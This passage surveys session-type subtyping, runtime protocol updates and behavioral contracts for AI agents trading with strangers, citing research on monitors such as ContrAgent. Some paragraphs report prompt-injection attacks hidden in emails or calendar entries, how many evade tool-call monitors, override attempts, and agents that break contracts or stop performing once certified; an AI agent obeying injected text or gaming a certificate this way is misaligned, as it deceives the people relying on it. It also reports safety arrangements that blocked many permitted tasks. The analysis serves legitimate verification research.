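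### Fewer outputs, more inputs

One program can safely replace another if, at every choice, it sends only labels the original might have sent and accepts every label the original accepted. Similarly, the replacement may accept a wider range of data values than the original and send a narrower one.

To test two strangers, a checker takes the dual of the supplier's type, which describes a perfectly matched buyer, and asks whether the actual buyer could replace that one. The perfect buyer can choose among `accept`, `decline` and `reserve`. The actual buyer uses only `accept` and `decline`, so it passes. Other changes to the original matched pair give these results:

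| Change | Still fits? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer never declines. | Yes | It sends fewer labels. |
| The buyer may also send `counter`. | No | The supplier has no code for `counter`. |
| The supplier drops `decline`. | No | The buyer may still send it. |
| The supplier accepts fractional quantities. | Yes | Whole numbers remain valid. |
| The buyer sends fractional quantities. | No | The supplier expects whole numbers. |

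The original motivation was upgrading servers. *Types and Subtypes for Correct Communication in Client-Server Systems* (Gay and Hole, 2003) describes a mathematics server that offers addition and sines. Its replacement adds subtraction and cosines, and computes the sine of any real number, not just whole ones. An old client that asks for the sine of 45 should still work. Without subtyping, a type checker rejects the old client and new server as a pair, whichever version of the type it uses. The old type doesn't list the server's new labels, and the new type requires a real number where the client sends a whole one. With subtyping, the type checker accepts the pair under either version.

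Anyone who borrows a checker should find out which subtyping convention it uses. In the talk *Subtyping Supports Safe Session Substitution*, Gay explains that Gay and Hole order channels while Honda and others order programs, so the "smaller" type in one convention is the larger type in the other. Both conventions allow the same upgrades, but an agent that mixed them up would reject the new server and accept one with missing features.

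*A Sound Algorithm for Asynchronous Session Subtyping and its Implementation* (Bravetti, Carbone and colleagues, 2019) reports that the check takes time proportional to the square of the size of the types when each sender waits for its receiver. Agents could easily run it before their first order. But the check compares labels as symbols, so a buyer that sends `confirm` fails against a supplier that expects `accept`, even if both companies use the two words to mean the same thing. Agents that are new to each other therefore need a shared vocabulary before the check is useful.

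### Reordering messages in a queue

When messages wait in a queue, a program can send one early without disturbing its partner. Asynchronous subtyping therefore lets a replacement program move a send ahead of a receive, but not a receive ahead of a send.

The check therefore accepts the misreading of "pays on shipment" in which both sides send first, because the buyer has only moved its payment ahead of a receive. It rejects the misreading in which both sides wait, because the buyer has moved its payment after a receive.

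A program can move a send ahead of a choice only if it would send the same message in every branch. Lange and Yoshida, in *On the Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping*, give the example of a client that makes a request, waits for "ok" or "ko", and then sends its data in both cases. An optimized client sends the data right after the request. The filter supplier, by contrast, can't send a dispatch date before it learns whether the buyer accepts, because a buyer that declines would never read it.

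With three or more parties, a program can also change the order in which it reads messages from different senders or sends messages to different receivers. In the trade with a carrier, the supplier waits for the buyer's money before telling the carrier to collect the goods. Asynchronous subtyping also accepts a supplier that calls the carrier as soon as the buyer has accepted, before any money arrives. No party deadlocks or receives an unexpected message, but the supplier no longer gets paid in advance, which was the reason for the original order. An agent that wants to keep such a commercial rule must check it separately.

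### Why no program can always decide

Suppose a supplier answers any number of requests for a quote, and a buyer sends two requests for every price it reads:

```
Supplier  =  μt. &{quote: !money; t,  stop: end}
Buyer     =  μt. ⊕{quote: ⊕{quote: ?money; t}}
```

The pair is safe because the supplier answers every request and the buyer eventually reads every price. But the backlog of unread prices grows by one in each round, so a checker that follows the exchange step by step never reaches the same state twice. It can't stop when the backlog gets long, because another pair of types might have a mismatch that appears only after a million rounds.

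Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro (2016), in *Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping*, proved that this difficulty has no general solution. They used queue machines, which have a finite set of rules and one unlimited queue and can compute anything a computer can. For any queue machine and input, they showed how to write two session types such that one is a subtype of the other exactly when the machine does not accept the input. No program can decide acceptance for every queue machine, so none can decide asynchronous subtyping for every pair of types. Lange and Yoshida proved the same result by storing the tape of a Turing machine in the two queues between a pair of programs. Researchers had earlier conjectured that an algorithm existed, and one earlier paper included an algorithm that turned out to run forever on some inputs.

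A follow-up paper, *On the Boundary between Decidability and Undecidability of Asynchronous Session Subtyping* (Bravetti, Carbone and Zavattaro, 2017), proves that reordering alone is enough to make the problem undecidable, even if replacements must keep the same menus of labels, neither dropping outputs nor adding inputs.

Ordinary purchases mostly avoid the problem. A backlog can grow without limit only in a loop, so a protocol without loops is always checkable. Lange and Yoshida also proved that compatibility is decidable for *half-duplex* exchanges, in which messages are never waiting in both directions at once. The two-party filter trade with payment in advance is half-duplex, even if the buyer can haggle indefinitely. Compatibility is also decidable for programs that alternate between sending and receiving, and for programs that never face a choice. If the parties already share a global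 type, they can check in polynomial time whether a new program follows that protocol without deadlock.

### Checks that can answer "I don't know"

For the remaining cases, researchers have written checkers that are *sound* but not *complete*, which means every pair they accept is safe, but they fail to confirm some safe pairs. The 2019 algorithm by Bravetti and colleagues treats the check as a game. The proposed replacement makes a move, and the original must match it, possibly by postponing some receives. If the original cannot match a move, the replacement is unsafe and the algorithm stops. It also stops when the game returns to an earlier position, or to one that differs only in having more postponed receives. It then tests whether the extra receives could cause a failure. It accepts the replacement if it can rule that out, and otherwise returns "I don't know".

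Their running example involves a hospital. A client sends a patient's data to a server, which replies "ok" or "ko". After a "ko", the client sends a report on the patient, which gets its own "ok" or "ko". A faster client sends the report and moves on to the next patient without waiting for that reply. This change can require an unlimited queue, which rules out methods that assume a maximum queue length, but the algorithm handles it. The change also shows how limited the "safe" guarantee is. After sending the new patient's data, the faster client next reads the reply to the old report. Unless the program keeps its own count, it will attach that reply to the wrong patient.

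Tools in everyday use are more cautious. Bacchiani, Bravetti and colleagues (2021) observe in *A Session Subtyping Tool (Extended Version)* that session-type implementations generally use Gay and Hole's relation, even in languages whose channels are queues. These implementations therefore reject safe reorderings. This mistake is tolerable between agents that are strangers, because a wrongly rejected pair can negotiate again or fall back on an exact match, while a wrongly accepted pair may deadlock after a payment has been made.

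*Abstract Subtyping for Asynchronous Multiparty Sessions*, by Bocchi, King and colleagues, presents a checker for more than two parties that also produces a certificate. A third party can verify the certificate without knowing how the checker works. This could suit agents from different companies particularly well, because the agent that wants to change its program could do the hard computation and send the certificate with its proposal.

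### Syntropy: a model proposes and a checker decides

A checker can evaluate a replacement but doesn't generate one. *Specification-Guided Synthesis of Deadlock-Free Communication Protocol Refinements with Large Language Models* (Li, Hou and Yoshida, 2026) presents Syntropy, a system that uses language models to generate types that could replace one party's session type.

The model writes each candidate token by token, while the system keeps several of the most probable drafts. After every token, a filter parses the unfinished draft, leaving holes for the missing parts, and discards the draft if it finds that no completion could be valid. For example, it would discard a replacement for the buyer that contained the label `counter`, because the original buyer never sends it. The filter misses some drafts that have no valid completion. A stricter checker based on the work of Bocchi and colleagues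 then compares each completed draft with the original and keeps it only if it can prove that the replacement is safe.

Li and colleagues tested five open models, four with about 7 billion parameters and one with 32 billion, on 100 protocols, 43 of them from the research literature. With the filter and checker on, between 95.6% and 99.5% of the grammatically correct outputs were valid, depending on the model. Here, "valid" means that Bocchi and colleagues' own checker accepted the output, so the true share could be higher. Every output should already have passed a checker built on the same method, so the two implementations presumably disagree on some cases. An agent could run Bocchi and colleagues' checker last and discard whatever it rejects.

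The team also tested the system with parts removed. For their main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, turning off the filter and checker cut validity from 99.2% to 60.4%. Removing the description of the grammar and rules from the prompt cut it only to 93.9%, but the model then produced fewer reorderings. Without any fine-tuning, 9.7% of the model's unfiltered outputs were valid. The filter and checker raised that considerably, but the types that passed were simple. Training on 602 examples raised the unfiltered figure to 31.2%, and the gains leveled off at around 9,500 examples. The filter and checker roughly tripled the number of tokens, from 8.6 million to 27.5 million.

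Li and colleagues then gave the same prompts to two much larger models without fine-tuning them. GPT-5.5 produced candidates for only 18 of the 100 protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro for 4, while the fine-tuned models covered all 100. Nearly all the candidates that the large models did produce were valid: 99.29% for GPT-5.5 and 95.65%, or 22 of 23, for DeepSeek. The paper lists 16 of DeepSeek's candidates as copies of the original protocol. A copy is always valid, so a model could reach full coverage by repeating its input. The low coverage therefore probably reflects how the large models responded to this prompt more than their ability to reason about subtyping, and the comparison is weak evidence that agents need a specially trained model.

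The design is more useful to agents than the percentages. Because the safety of an output depends on the final checker, any model can make the proposals, including a stranger's. But the checker doesn't assess whether a replacement is a good idea, and it would accept the supplier that calls the carrier before receiving the money. Syntropy also needs a session type to start from, and agents that have negotiated in English don't have one yet.

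### Switching one party at a time

Subtyping is also useful when two parties want to change a protocol they are already using. Suppose the buyer orders filters every month in one long session, paying before dispatch. After half a year, the two companies agree that the supplier will ship first:

```
            Buyer                    Supplier
Old         !money; ?date            ?money; !date
New         ?date; !money            !date; ?money
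```

The old pair is dual, and so is the new one. But if the buyer's program switches a month before the supplier's, the buyer waits for the date while the supplier waits for the money, and they deadlock. If the supplier's program switches first, both sides send first, their messages wait in the queues, and the month's trade completes. The buyer can then switch at any time.

Subtyping predicts this difference. The supplier's new part only moves a send forward, which makes it an asynchronous subtype of the old part, so the supplier can change alone. The buyer's new part moves a send back. Agents could plan a protocol change by looking for an order of switching in which every intermediate combination passes the check. Sometimes no such order exists, and the parties have to change together. Li and colleagues mention an aggregator that collects updates from two computers training a shared model.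 If the aggregator stops accepting updates from one of them and nothing else changes, the system deadlocks.

Messages already in transit can also be misread after a change of protocol. Suppose the buyer's payment of 4,000 is still in the queue when the supplier's program switches to a new protocol whose first message is a quantity. If the program reads bare numbers, it would record an order for 4,000 filters. Agora puts the protocol document's hash in every request, which would prevent this error because the supplier could tell that the payment belongs to the old document. The hash would not help with a deadlock, because both parties are waiting and neither sends a message that could carry it.

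### Limits on when and how an update happens

If designers know the alternatives in advance, they can write the change into the protocol as an ordinary choice:

```
Supplier → Buyer : {
  keep:    Buyer → Supplier : ⟨money⟩.
           Supplier → Buyer : ⟨date⟩. end,
  switch:  Supplier → Buyer : ⟨date⟩.
           Buyer → Supplier : ⟨money⟩. end }
```

The supplier announces each month which order applies, the buyer has code for both, and the usual theorems hold. Renegotiation is harder because it can produce an arrangement nobody had thought of when the session began.

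Dalla Preda and colleagues address this case in *Dynamic Choreographies* (2016). A *choreography* is a single program that describes the actions of all participants, much as a global type describes all their messages. Programmers mark some blocks of it as *scopes*, which updates can replace while the system is running. If one scope contained both payment and dispatch, an update could reverse their order for next month's trade, but it could not take effect between the buyer's payment and the supplier's shipment.

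All the participants in a scope must also select the same update, which is hard to arrange by hand because updates can appear and disappear while the program runs. Dalla Preda and colleagues therefore have programmers write each update as a choreography too. In the choreography, a single step applies the update to every participant involved, and a compiler generates code for each participant that preserves this behavior. Their implementation, AIOCJ, consists of a development environment, a compiler and a runtime system.

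Coppo, Dezani-Ciancaglini and Venneri's *Self-Adaptive Multiparty Sessions* (2015) starts from global types instead. Each participant runs under a monitor projected from the global type. The session adapts by moving to a new global type with new monitors, so, as in dynamic choreographies, no participant rewrites only its own part.

Agents that negotiate freely meet some of these limits by accident. Agora's demonstrations used single requests with single replies, so the gap between exchanges was a natural place to change documents. Agents in the Agent Network Protocol restart the whole negotiation, including the joint tests, when requirements change. Neither design includes a rule for what should happen to a half-finished trade. An agent that writes "from now on, please ship first" in the middle of an order has changed the rules at a point where no scope would allow it.

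Two agents could fix this by agreeing that each will finish the open order under the old rules, send a marker, and use the new rules for everything after it. If the queues keep messages in order, the marker shows each receiver where the old protocol ends.

Whether anyone else needs to take part depends on the change. If the buyer and the supplier reverse the order of payment and dispatch, the carrier still waits for an instruction and an address and then sends a date, so its local type stays the same and it doesn't need to know. If they agree that the carrier will collect the money at the door, the carrier needs a new program before the first such delivery. Agents could find out who is affected by projecting the new global type onto each party and comparing the resulting local types with the old ones, but they can't do this if they have only an English document.

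Free negotiation clearly fails the requirement that all the parts come from one formal description. Agora's hash identifies only a text, from which each agent writes its own routine. Li and colleagues similarly say that systems in which models build or adapt protocols at runtime are not grounded in formal specifications. Even with a formal description, agents from separate companies usually don't share a runtime system like AIOCJ's that could update them all, so each company would have to trust the others to install their parts.

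## Behavioral contracts and agents that may break them

A supplier can submit a session type that passes every compatibility check, then take the buyer's money and ship nothing. Its program may have a bug, its language model may lose track of the order, or its owner may decide to keep the money.

Computer scientists use "contract" in two senses. In research on web services, a contract is an abstract description of how a service behaves, much like a session type, and the main question is whether two descriptions are compatible. In software engineering, a contract is a promise that a component will deliver a stated result if the caller supplies what the component needs. Bertrand Meyer built the programming language Eiffel around this idea in the 1980s and called it *design by contract*. Most contracts for AI agents follow Meyer's sense, so they bind one agent and don't establish whether the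 other side's promises match.

### Compliance

Castagna, Gesbert and Padovani worked out a theory of service descriptions in *A Theory of Contracts for Web Services* (2008; journal version 2009). A client *complies* with a service if every possible interaction between the two descriptions leads to a point that the client's description marks as success. The relation is one-sided. Suppose a buyer only wants to know the price:

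```
Buyer     =  !int; ?money; end
Supplier  =  ?int; !money; &{accept: ?money; !date; end,  decline: end}
```

These types are not dual, and session subtyping also rejects the pair. The buyer still complies because it always gets its price, even though the supplier is left waiting for an answer. If both companies want to finish, compliance must hold in both directions.

The theory also handles replacements that would otherwise be unsafe. In its contract language, a client can offer several actions and use whichever one the service supports. An old buyer program might still contain code for `reserve`, written when suppliers held goods for free. That code never runs while the supplier lacks the option. If the supplier adds a `reserve` that requires a deposit, the old code runs and gets stuck. Castagna and colleagues put a *filter* between the two programs, which here would block `reserve`.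 An algorithm can decide whether some filter makes a replacement safe.

### Advertising a contract and failing to keep it

Compliance guarantees a successful exchange only if both programs behave as described. Bartoletti, Tuosto, Zunino and colleagues dropped that condition in *contract-oriented computing*, which they developed from about 2010. Agents that do not trust one another advertise contracts at runtime, and a broker opens a session between two agents whose contracts comply. Either agent may then break its contract. Of the older theories, this is the closest to the situation of AI agents that meet as strangers.

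Bartoletti, Tuosto and Zunino presented its core language, CO2, in *Contracts in Distributed Systems* (2011). The command `tell` advertises a contract and `do` performs an action in a session. Here is a simplified supplier that deals with a buyer in session u and a carrier in session v:

```
tell u:  ?money; !date         advertise to buyers
tell v:  !address; ?slot       advertise to carriers
do u     ?money                take the buyer's payment
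do v     !address              tell the carrier where to deliver
do v     ?slot                 wait for a collection slot
do u     !date                 send the buyer a dispatch date
```

A party is *culpable* while its contract requires it to make the next move. Once the money arrives, for example, the supplier is culpable toward the buyer until it sends the date. Culpability is normal and usually brief. An agent is *honest* if it can always make the moves it owes, in every session and every possible environment, even among agents that break their own contracts.

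The supplier above is dishonest, even if its owner meant well, because honesty in this theory is a property of the program. If no carrier takes up the second contract, or if the carrier never offers a slot, the supplier never sends the date. It then stays culpable toward a buyer who did everything right, and the buyer loses its money.

To become honest, the supplier has to promise less and plan for the carrier's failure:

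```
?money; ⊕{ship: !date; end,  refund: !money; end}
```

If the supplier's program waits two days for a slot and then chooses `refund`, the supplier can always clear itself of blame, whatever the carrier does. The buyer now has a weaker promise, but the supplier can keep it without depending on anyone else.

No program can decide for every agent whether it is honest. A supplier written in CO2 can take the money, run an arbitrary calculation, and send the date only after the calculation ends. This supplier is honest if and only if the calculation ends, so a program that could test every agent for honesty would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do.

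*Honesty by Typing* (Bartoletti, Scalas, Tuosto and Zunino, 2013; journal version 2016) recovers a useful part of the guarantee with a type system that summarizes what a program may do in each session and checks the summary. The check always finishes, and every program that passes is honest in all environments, with or without message queues, but some honest programs fail. *Verifiable Abstractions for Contract-Oriented Systems* (Bartoletti, Murgia, Scalas and Zunino, 2017) makes a similar tradeoff using model checking, which explores a program's possible states automatically. To keep the search manageable, it ignores data values and treats the other parties as unpredictable.

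These methods still have no code to examine when a language model composes its own moves. But honesty requires only that the agent can always make *some* move that the contract allows. Engineers could wrap the model in a short program that lets it choose while time remains and sends `refund` when time runs out. If a type checker verified this wrapper, the agent would be honest even with a model inside it. This works only if the contract contains an exit such as `refund`, and the owner has to accept losing sales when the model lapses.

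A 2015 extension by Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues adds deadlines to contracts, and a party that misses one becomes culpable. The same group built middleware that matches compliant contracts, monitors the sessions, and lowers the reputation of parties that break their contracts. This penalty only works if the party persists, but Ye and Tan's *Agent Contracts* (2026) notes that language-model agents usually exist for one task and then disappear, leaving no agent to sanction. Any penalty has to reach the company behind the agent. Ye and Tan instead stop an agent when it exceeds a preset budget for time, money or computation. They recount a case from late 2025 in which two agents that were never deadlocked kept asking each other for clarification for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000.

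Today's agents do advertise their skills, but in a weaker form. Red Hat's *Auditing behavioral compliance* (2026) points out that an agent on A2A publishes a card listing its skills and others rely on it, but nothing in the delegation chain detects an agent that does something else. Red Hat's remedy is to test agents with synthetic tasks and inspect traces of their behavior.

### From "always" to "with probability p"

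*Agent Behavioral Contracts* (Bhardwaj, 2026) assumes that a language model will sometimes break some rules. The contract has *preconditions*, which must hold at the start; *invariants*, which constrain the agent's state; *governance* rules, which constrain its actions; and a *recovery* mechanism. Each invariant or governance rule is either hard or soft. For the filter buyer, "never pay more than 400" would be hard, since a single violation breaches the contract. "Keep a professional tone" would be soft, since the agent can lapse and correct itself.

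An agent *(p, δ, k)-satisfies* its contract over a session of T steps if, given that the preconditions hold, two things are true:

```
Hard:  P[ all hard rules hold at every step from 0 to T ]  ≥  p

Soft:  P[ whenever the share of soft rules satisfied falls below 1 − δ,
          it returns to at least 1 − δ within k steps ]    ≥  p
```

With p = 0.99, δ = 0.1 and k = 3, the agent must break no hard rules in at least 99% of sessions. It must also recover within three steps whenever it breaks more than 10% of the soft rules, again in at least 99% of sessions.

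Bhardwaj illustrates the value of recovery with an agent that complies at each step with probability 0.99. Over 100 independent steps, it stays compliant throughout with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. If recovery repairs 95% of violations, the probability that every violation gets repaired is at least 1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 95%. The two percentages describe different events, because recovery does not change how often the agent breaks its rules. Repairing a violation afterward is fine for tone, but an agent that has paid 4,000 for filters cannot recover by phrasing its next message better.

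*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) argues that if automatic recovery means relaxing a limit after a violation, an adversary can provoke violations until the limit is useless. The remedies Bhardwaj lists, such as prompting the model again or calling a human, do not relax limits. The objection does apply to an idea Bhardwaj leaves for future work, in which contracts adjust p, δ and k according to the agent's record.

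The paper's main theorem concerns *drift*, an agent's gradual departure from its contract over a long session. The drift score D runs from 0 to 1. It combines the weighted share of rules the agent is breaking with the distance between its recent mix of actions and the mix in a well-behaved reference session. Bhardwaj models the score with a standard equation, the Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process:

```
dD  =  (α − γD) dt  +  σ dW
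```

Here α is the rate at which the agent drifts on its own, γ is how strongly enforcement pulls it back, and σ dW is random noise. By the Drift Bounds Theorem, D settles into a normal distribution with mean α/γ and variance σ²/(2γ). The chance that D exceeds this mean by η or more is at most exp(−γη²/σ²).

The mathematics is correct for any agent that obeys the equation, but there is little evidence that agents do. In twelve-turn sessions with four models, GPT-5.2's drift score stayed near 0.083 for eight turns and then rose to 0.169 by the last. Bhardwaj reads the trajectories as confirming the theorem, but a score that doubles in the final third of a session has not settled. The main condition, γ > α, guarantees little, because it only keeps average drift below 1 and the score cannot exceed 1 by definition. The experiment did not measure drift in agents without a contract, so it could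 not show that contracts reduce drift.

### What the contract experiments measured

The central experiment tested seven models on ten financial-advice tasks, in 420 sessions of six turns each. Half the sessions had the contract's rules in the prompt, a monitor, and re-prompting after soft violations. The other half used the same tasks without the rules. GPT-4o-mini judged every turn against twelve constraints.

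Hard compliance, the average share of hard rules satisfied, ranged from 88% to 100% with contracts and from 84% to 100% without them. Only two models improved by a statistically significant amount. Mistral Large 3, which had the 88%, averaged 4.23 hard violations per contracted session. Under Bhardwaj's definition a single hard violation is a breach, so p depends on how many sessions had none, which the paper does not report and hard compliance does not measure. The monitor logged hard violations in these experiments but did not block them, so a buyer's agent under the same arrangement would still have sent the 4,000.

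Contracted agents averaged 6.15 soft violations per session, while uncontracted agents averaged 0.10. Bhardwaj calls this a transparency effect, meaning that the contract exposes violations that would otherwise go unseen. But Bhardwaj also reports that the same evaluator later scored the uncontracted transcripts and found almost no violations. If so, the contracted agents did break the soft rules about sixty times as often, and visibility cannot explain the gap. The August 2026 sequel instead says the uncontracted figure is near zero by construction, because those agents had no way to report violations. Under either explanation, the comparison provides no evidence that contracts make agents behave better.

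Recovery depended heavily on the model. In the twelve-turn sessions, re-prompting succeeded every time for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6, half the time for Llama 3.3 70B, and 17% of the time for Mistral Large 3. Contract language in the prompt, such as the word "prohibited", also triggered the cloud provider's default content filter, which blocked 40–60% of legitimate sessions until Bhardwaj switched to a looser setting.

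### Combining agents that fail together

Suppose agent A hands its work to agent B. Bhardwaj's first paper gives conditions under which their contracts combine: A's output must have the type B expects, it must satisfy B's preconditions, the two sets of governance rules must not conflict, and A's recovery must not spoil B's input. If the agents' failures are also independent, the chain's probability of success is at least the product of the probabilities for each agent and handoff. For five agents at 0.95 and four handoffs at 0.98, this lower bound is about 0.71. The result covers work that moves in one direction along a chain, whereas the filter buyer and supplier send messages back and forth.

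*Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested the assumption that agents fail independently and found it badly wrong. Two agents running the same model attempted 6,000 retail and financial tasks, and ordinary code, rather than a model, scored the results. Agent A failed 39.4% of the tasks and agent B failed 37.2%. If the failures had been independent, both agents would have failed on 14.6% of the tasks, but both failed on 36.3%. When at least one agent failed a task, both did 90.0% of the time.

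How correlated failure affects a guarantee depends on why there are two agents. If both must succeed, correlation helps, because their failures fall on the same tasks. In the sequel, both agents succeeded on 59.7% of tasks, while multiplying their individual success rates predicts 38.1%. If the second agent checks the first one's work, correlation hurts, because the checker is more likely to miss the same mistakes. The first paper warned that multiplying is too optimistic for a chain of agents that share a model, but the sequel shows that it underestimates the chance that every agent succeeds.

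Some of the correlation in the handoff arrangement could come from agent A passing bad work to agent B, but the correlation also appeared in the other two arrangements, where the agents never saw each other's output. Replacing one agent's model with a different one reduced the correlation in all three arrangements. Changing the vendor as well made no reliable further difference. The replacement models also differed in ability, so the experiment does not show whether ability or way of thinking mattered more.

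Without independence, the classical lower bound on the chance that all m agents succeed is:

```
max(0,  p1 + p2 + ... + pm − (m − 1))
```

For four agents with success rates of 0.75 each, that bound is zero. Bhardwaj and colleagues improve on it by also measuring how often pairs and triples of agents succeed together. A linear program then finds the worst case among all joint patterns of success and failure consistent with those measurements, allowing for sampling error. With four agents on 717 tasks, the pair measurements alone guaranteed a success rate of at least 24.6%. Adding triples raised the bound to 41.2%, and the observed rate was 53.3%. They also show why it is dangerous to fit a standard statistical model of the correlation instead. In a simulated case designed to mislead the model, its nominal 95% bound held in 36% of trials with 250 tasks. With 2,000 tasks it held in only 1%,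 because the extra data narrowed the interval around the wrong answer.

### What p is measured over

Honesty requires an agent to keep its contracts in every environment, whereas (p, δ, k)-satisfaction only requires it to do so with some probability, and the definition doesn't specify the population over which that probability is measured. In practice, the population depends on the tasks someone chose, the session length, the model's random choices and what the other party wrote.

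An agent's compliance depends a good deal on the other party. In a separate test, Bhardwaj inserted adversarial messages at the third turn. Contradictory policy instructions cut Llama 3.3 70B's hard compliance from 1.000 to 0.933. A crude attempt to override Mistral Large 3's instructions raised its compliance from 0.906 to 1.000, apparently because the model became more cautious. The agents and the contract had not changed, so a compliance rate measured with one kind of counterpart can be too high or too low for another.

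One could define p over the model's own randomness alone and require it to hold for every possible counterpart. This probabilistic version of honesty would be useful, but testing cannot establish it, because no sample of conversations represents every counterpart, and a hostile counterpart will look for the message on which the agent does worst.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (Song, 2026) makes the population explicit with a library of scenarios. An agent is ready for release only if it obeys each safety rule in all k repeated trials of each relevant scenario. This prevents a good average from hiding a dangerous weakness, but a small k proves little. An agent that breaks a rule one time in twenty still has a 60% chance of passing ten trials. Song offers no proofs, and the library does not cover interfaces that agents invent after it is written.

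Bhardwaj and colleagues state that each of their certificates applies only to a particular mix of tasks, particular model versions and a particular arrangement of agents. When two agents that have not worked together before negotiate a new interface, they have probably changed the mix of tasks and the arrangement, and perhaps neither knows which model the other runs. So p does not carry over to their first contact.

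Once the agents trade, they can count successes and failures. The sequel includes a test that remains valid however often someone checks the results. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the supplier succeeds at most 80% of the time. With one suitable bet size, each success multiplies the stake by 1.125 and each failure halves it. The buyer certifies the supplier when the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, which limits the risk of a false certificate to 5%. This takes at least 26 orders, even if all of them succeed. With the boldest bet, 14 straight successes are enough, the fewest possible for any valid test at this risk. Certifying a 99% success rate at the same risk takes at least 299 orders.

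Even then, the certificate describes past behavior. It remains in force once issued, and Bhardwaj and colleagues confirmed that their software does not withdraw it even after 340 consecutive failures. This is statistically correct, because the earlier successes are still evidence against the claim. But a supplier could deliver reliably until it had the certificate and then stop.

### Contracts on an agent's own actions

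*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, September 2026) introduces ContrAgent, which returns to rules without probabilities. ContrAgent observes the agent's *tool calls*, the structured requests through which a model makes a payment or changes a record. A contract has an assumption about the environment and a guarantee about the agent. Both are formulas in a temporal logic for finite sequences of actions, which can express "always" and "eventually". Each formula corresponds to a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states that reads the sequence one action at a time. In the paper's example, the agent may issue refunds only after approval and only up to 42 dollars. If it proposes a refund of 50 dollars, the monitor rejects the call before any money moves.

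The monitor gives each contract one of three values. FAIL means the agent has broken its guarantee in a way that it cannot later fix, IDLE means the environment has broken the assumption, and ACTIVE covers everything else. If the agent has not yet performed a duty, the contract stays ACTIVE until the session ends, when the unperformed duty counts as a failure.

On SOPBench, a benchmark of customer-service procedures in seven domains, the researchers compared four arrangements of the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash:

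| Arrangement | Permitted tasks completed | Forbidden tasks blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No procedure given | 91% | 32% |
| Procedure in the prompt | 64% | 94% |
| Second model judges each call | 24% | 98% |
| ContrAgent | 90% | 98% |

The benchmark supplies each procedure in a structured form that translates almost directly into contracts, which favored ContrAgent. But with a weaker version of Gemini, ContrAgent still blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, while putting the procedure in the prompt blocked only 45%.

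The other tests show what a check on tool calls misses. Xiao and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on 22 models in which text hidden in an email or calendar entry tries to hijack the agent. The monitor cut the attackers' success rate from 18.0% to 5.3%. Of the attacks that still succeeded, 82% involved no malicious tool call. For example, some only changed the agent's written answer. In another benchmark, ContrAgent checked whether agents that reached the right outcome had followed the rules on the way. Depending on the domain, Claude 3.7 completed 25% to 60% of tasks correctly in all four attempts, but it broke at least one rule on every one of those tasks. Much of this is due to one fairly harmless violation. In 97–99% of the successful runs, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same turn, which the rules forbid.

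This kind of guarantee still holds, within limits, when the other agent is a stranger. The filter buyer's company controls its own payment tool, which has an amount field whatever interface the agents negotiate. A contract that caps payments at 400 would block payment of the 4,000 invoice even if no one had noticed the ambiguity about boxes. The contract would not settle what the price was, and the supplier might still believe the buyer owes 3,600 more.

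ContrAgent treats other agents as part of the environment, so each company writes its own contract and checks it alone. Suppose each reads "pays on shipment" in its own favor:

```
            Assumption      Guarantee
Buyer       F notice        G(notice → F pay)
Supplier    F pay           G(pay → F notice)
```

Each agent promises to act once the other has, so they deadlock as before, and the session ends. Neither agent has violated its contract, because each contract assumes that the other agent acts first, and neither did. Each company's monitor reports that its own agent behaved correctly and that the environment, meaning the other company, failed.

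Abadi and Lamport identified the underlying problem in *Composing Specifications* (1993). Two components may each rely on the other's promise if the assumptions are safety properties, but this reasoning is invalid when each waits for the other to eventually act. A broker in contract-oriented computing would have compared the two contracts, found that they do not comply with each other, and refused to open the session. ContrAgent's contracts could support a similar comparison if the companies exchanged them first and used the same names for "notice" and "pay".

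## What a monitor can establish from messages alone

In the filter trade, the buyer's company has no access to the supplier's program, and if a language model writes the supplier's messages, there is no code to type-check. The buyer can still record the messages and compare them with the agreed protocol. What the buyer can prove from this record depends on what the messages mean, a question computer scientists argued about in the 1990s when they designed the first common languages for software agents.

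### Messages defined by belief

The Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML) grew out of a US defense research program of the late 1980s. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) drafted a competing standard in the 1990s. In both languages, each message has content and a type, such as "tell" or "inform". Both formally defined these types in terms of the agents' beliefs and intentions. In Arcol, the France Télécom language on which FIPA based its standard, an agent may inform another of a statement only if it believes the statement and believes that the other agent does not. Under that rule, the supplier couldn't close the deal by writing "so the price is 40 per filter", because it would believe that the buyer already agreed.

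Wooldridge (1999), in *Verifying that Agents Implement a Communication Language*, explains why nobody could check compliance with such definitions. If a rule requires the sender of "inform" to believe the content, that rule is a specification for the sender's program. Verifying compliance would mean proving that the program meets the specification, as with any other software. But nobody knew how to determine an agent's beliefs from its program, so the proof could not begin. Wooldridge (2000), in *Semantic issues in the verification of agent communication languages*, calls a definition verifiable if an independent observer could determine whether an agent conforms to it.

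Wooldridge addressed this by replacing belief with a precise notion of knowledge. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every possible state of the whole system that is consistent with the agent's current state, meaning its position in its program and the values of its variables. This makes it possible to prove that an agent follows the rule for "inform", but the proof requires the agent's program. The supplier may regard that program as a trade secret, and if a language model runs the agent, the proof would have to cover every text the model might produce.

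### Messages defined by public commitments

Singh, in *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, proposed a definition that doesn't require access to the program. A customer who presses "submit" on a shop's website authorizes a charge, whatever the customer believed or intended at the time. Singh treats an agent's message in the same way, as an act that creates commitments in public. If C(x, y, p) means that x is committed to y that p holds, two of the definitions are:

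```
inform(x, y, p)     C(x, y, p)                 the content is true
                    C(x, y, x believes p)      the sender is sincere

promise(x, y, p)    C(x, y, p will happen)     the sender will deliver
                    C(x, y, x intends p)       the sender means to
```

The sender also commits to the agents' group that it has reason to know what it reports, or that it can do what it promises.

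The definition still includes belief, but only as something the sender claims. An observer can test the claim that the filters have shipped by checking whether they have. Testing the sender's sincerity would mean inferring its beliefs from its other behavior, and Singh concludes that agents in open systems cannot rely on sincerity. If the supplier reports a shipment that never happened, it has broken a commitment, whether it lied or misread its own records. The buyer would like to know which, since a dishonest supplier is a worse partner than a careless one, but it may never be able to tell from the messages.

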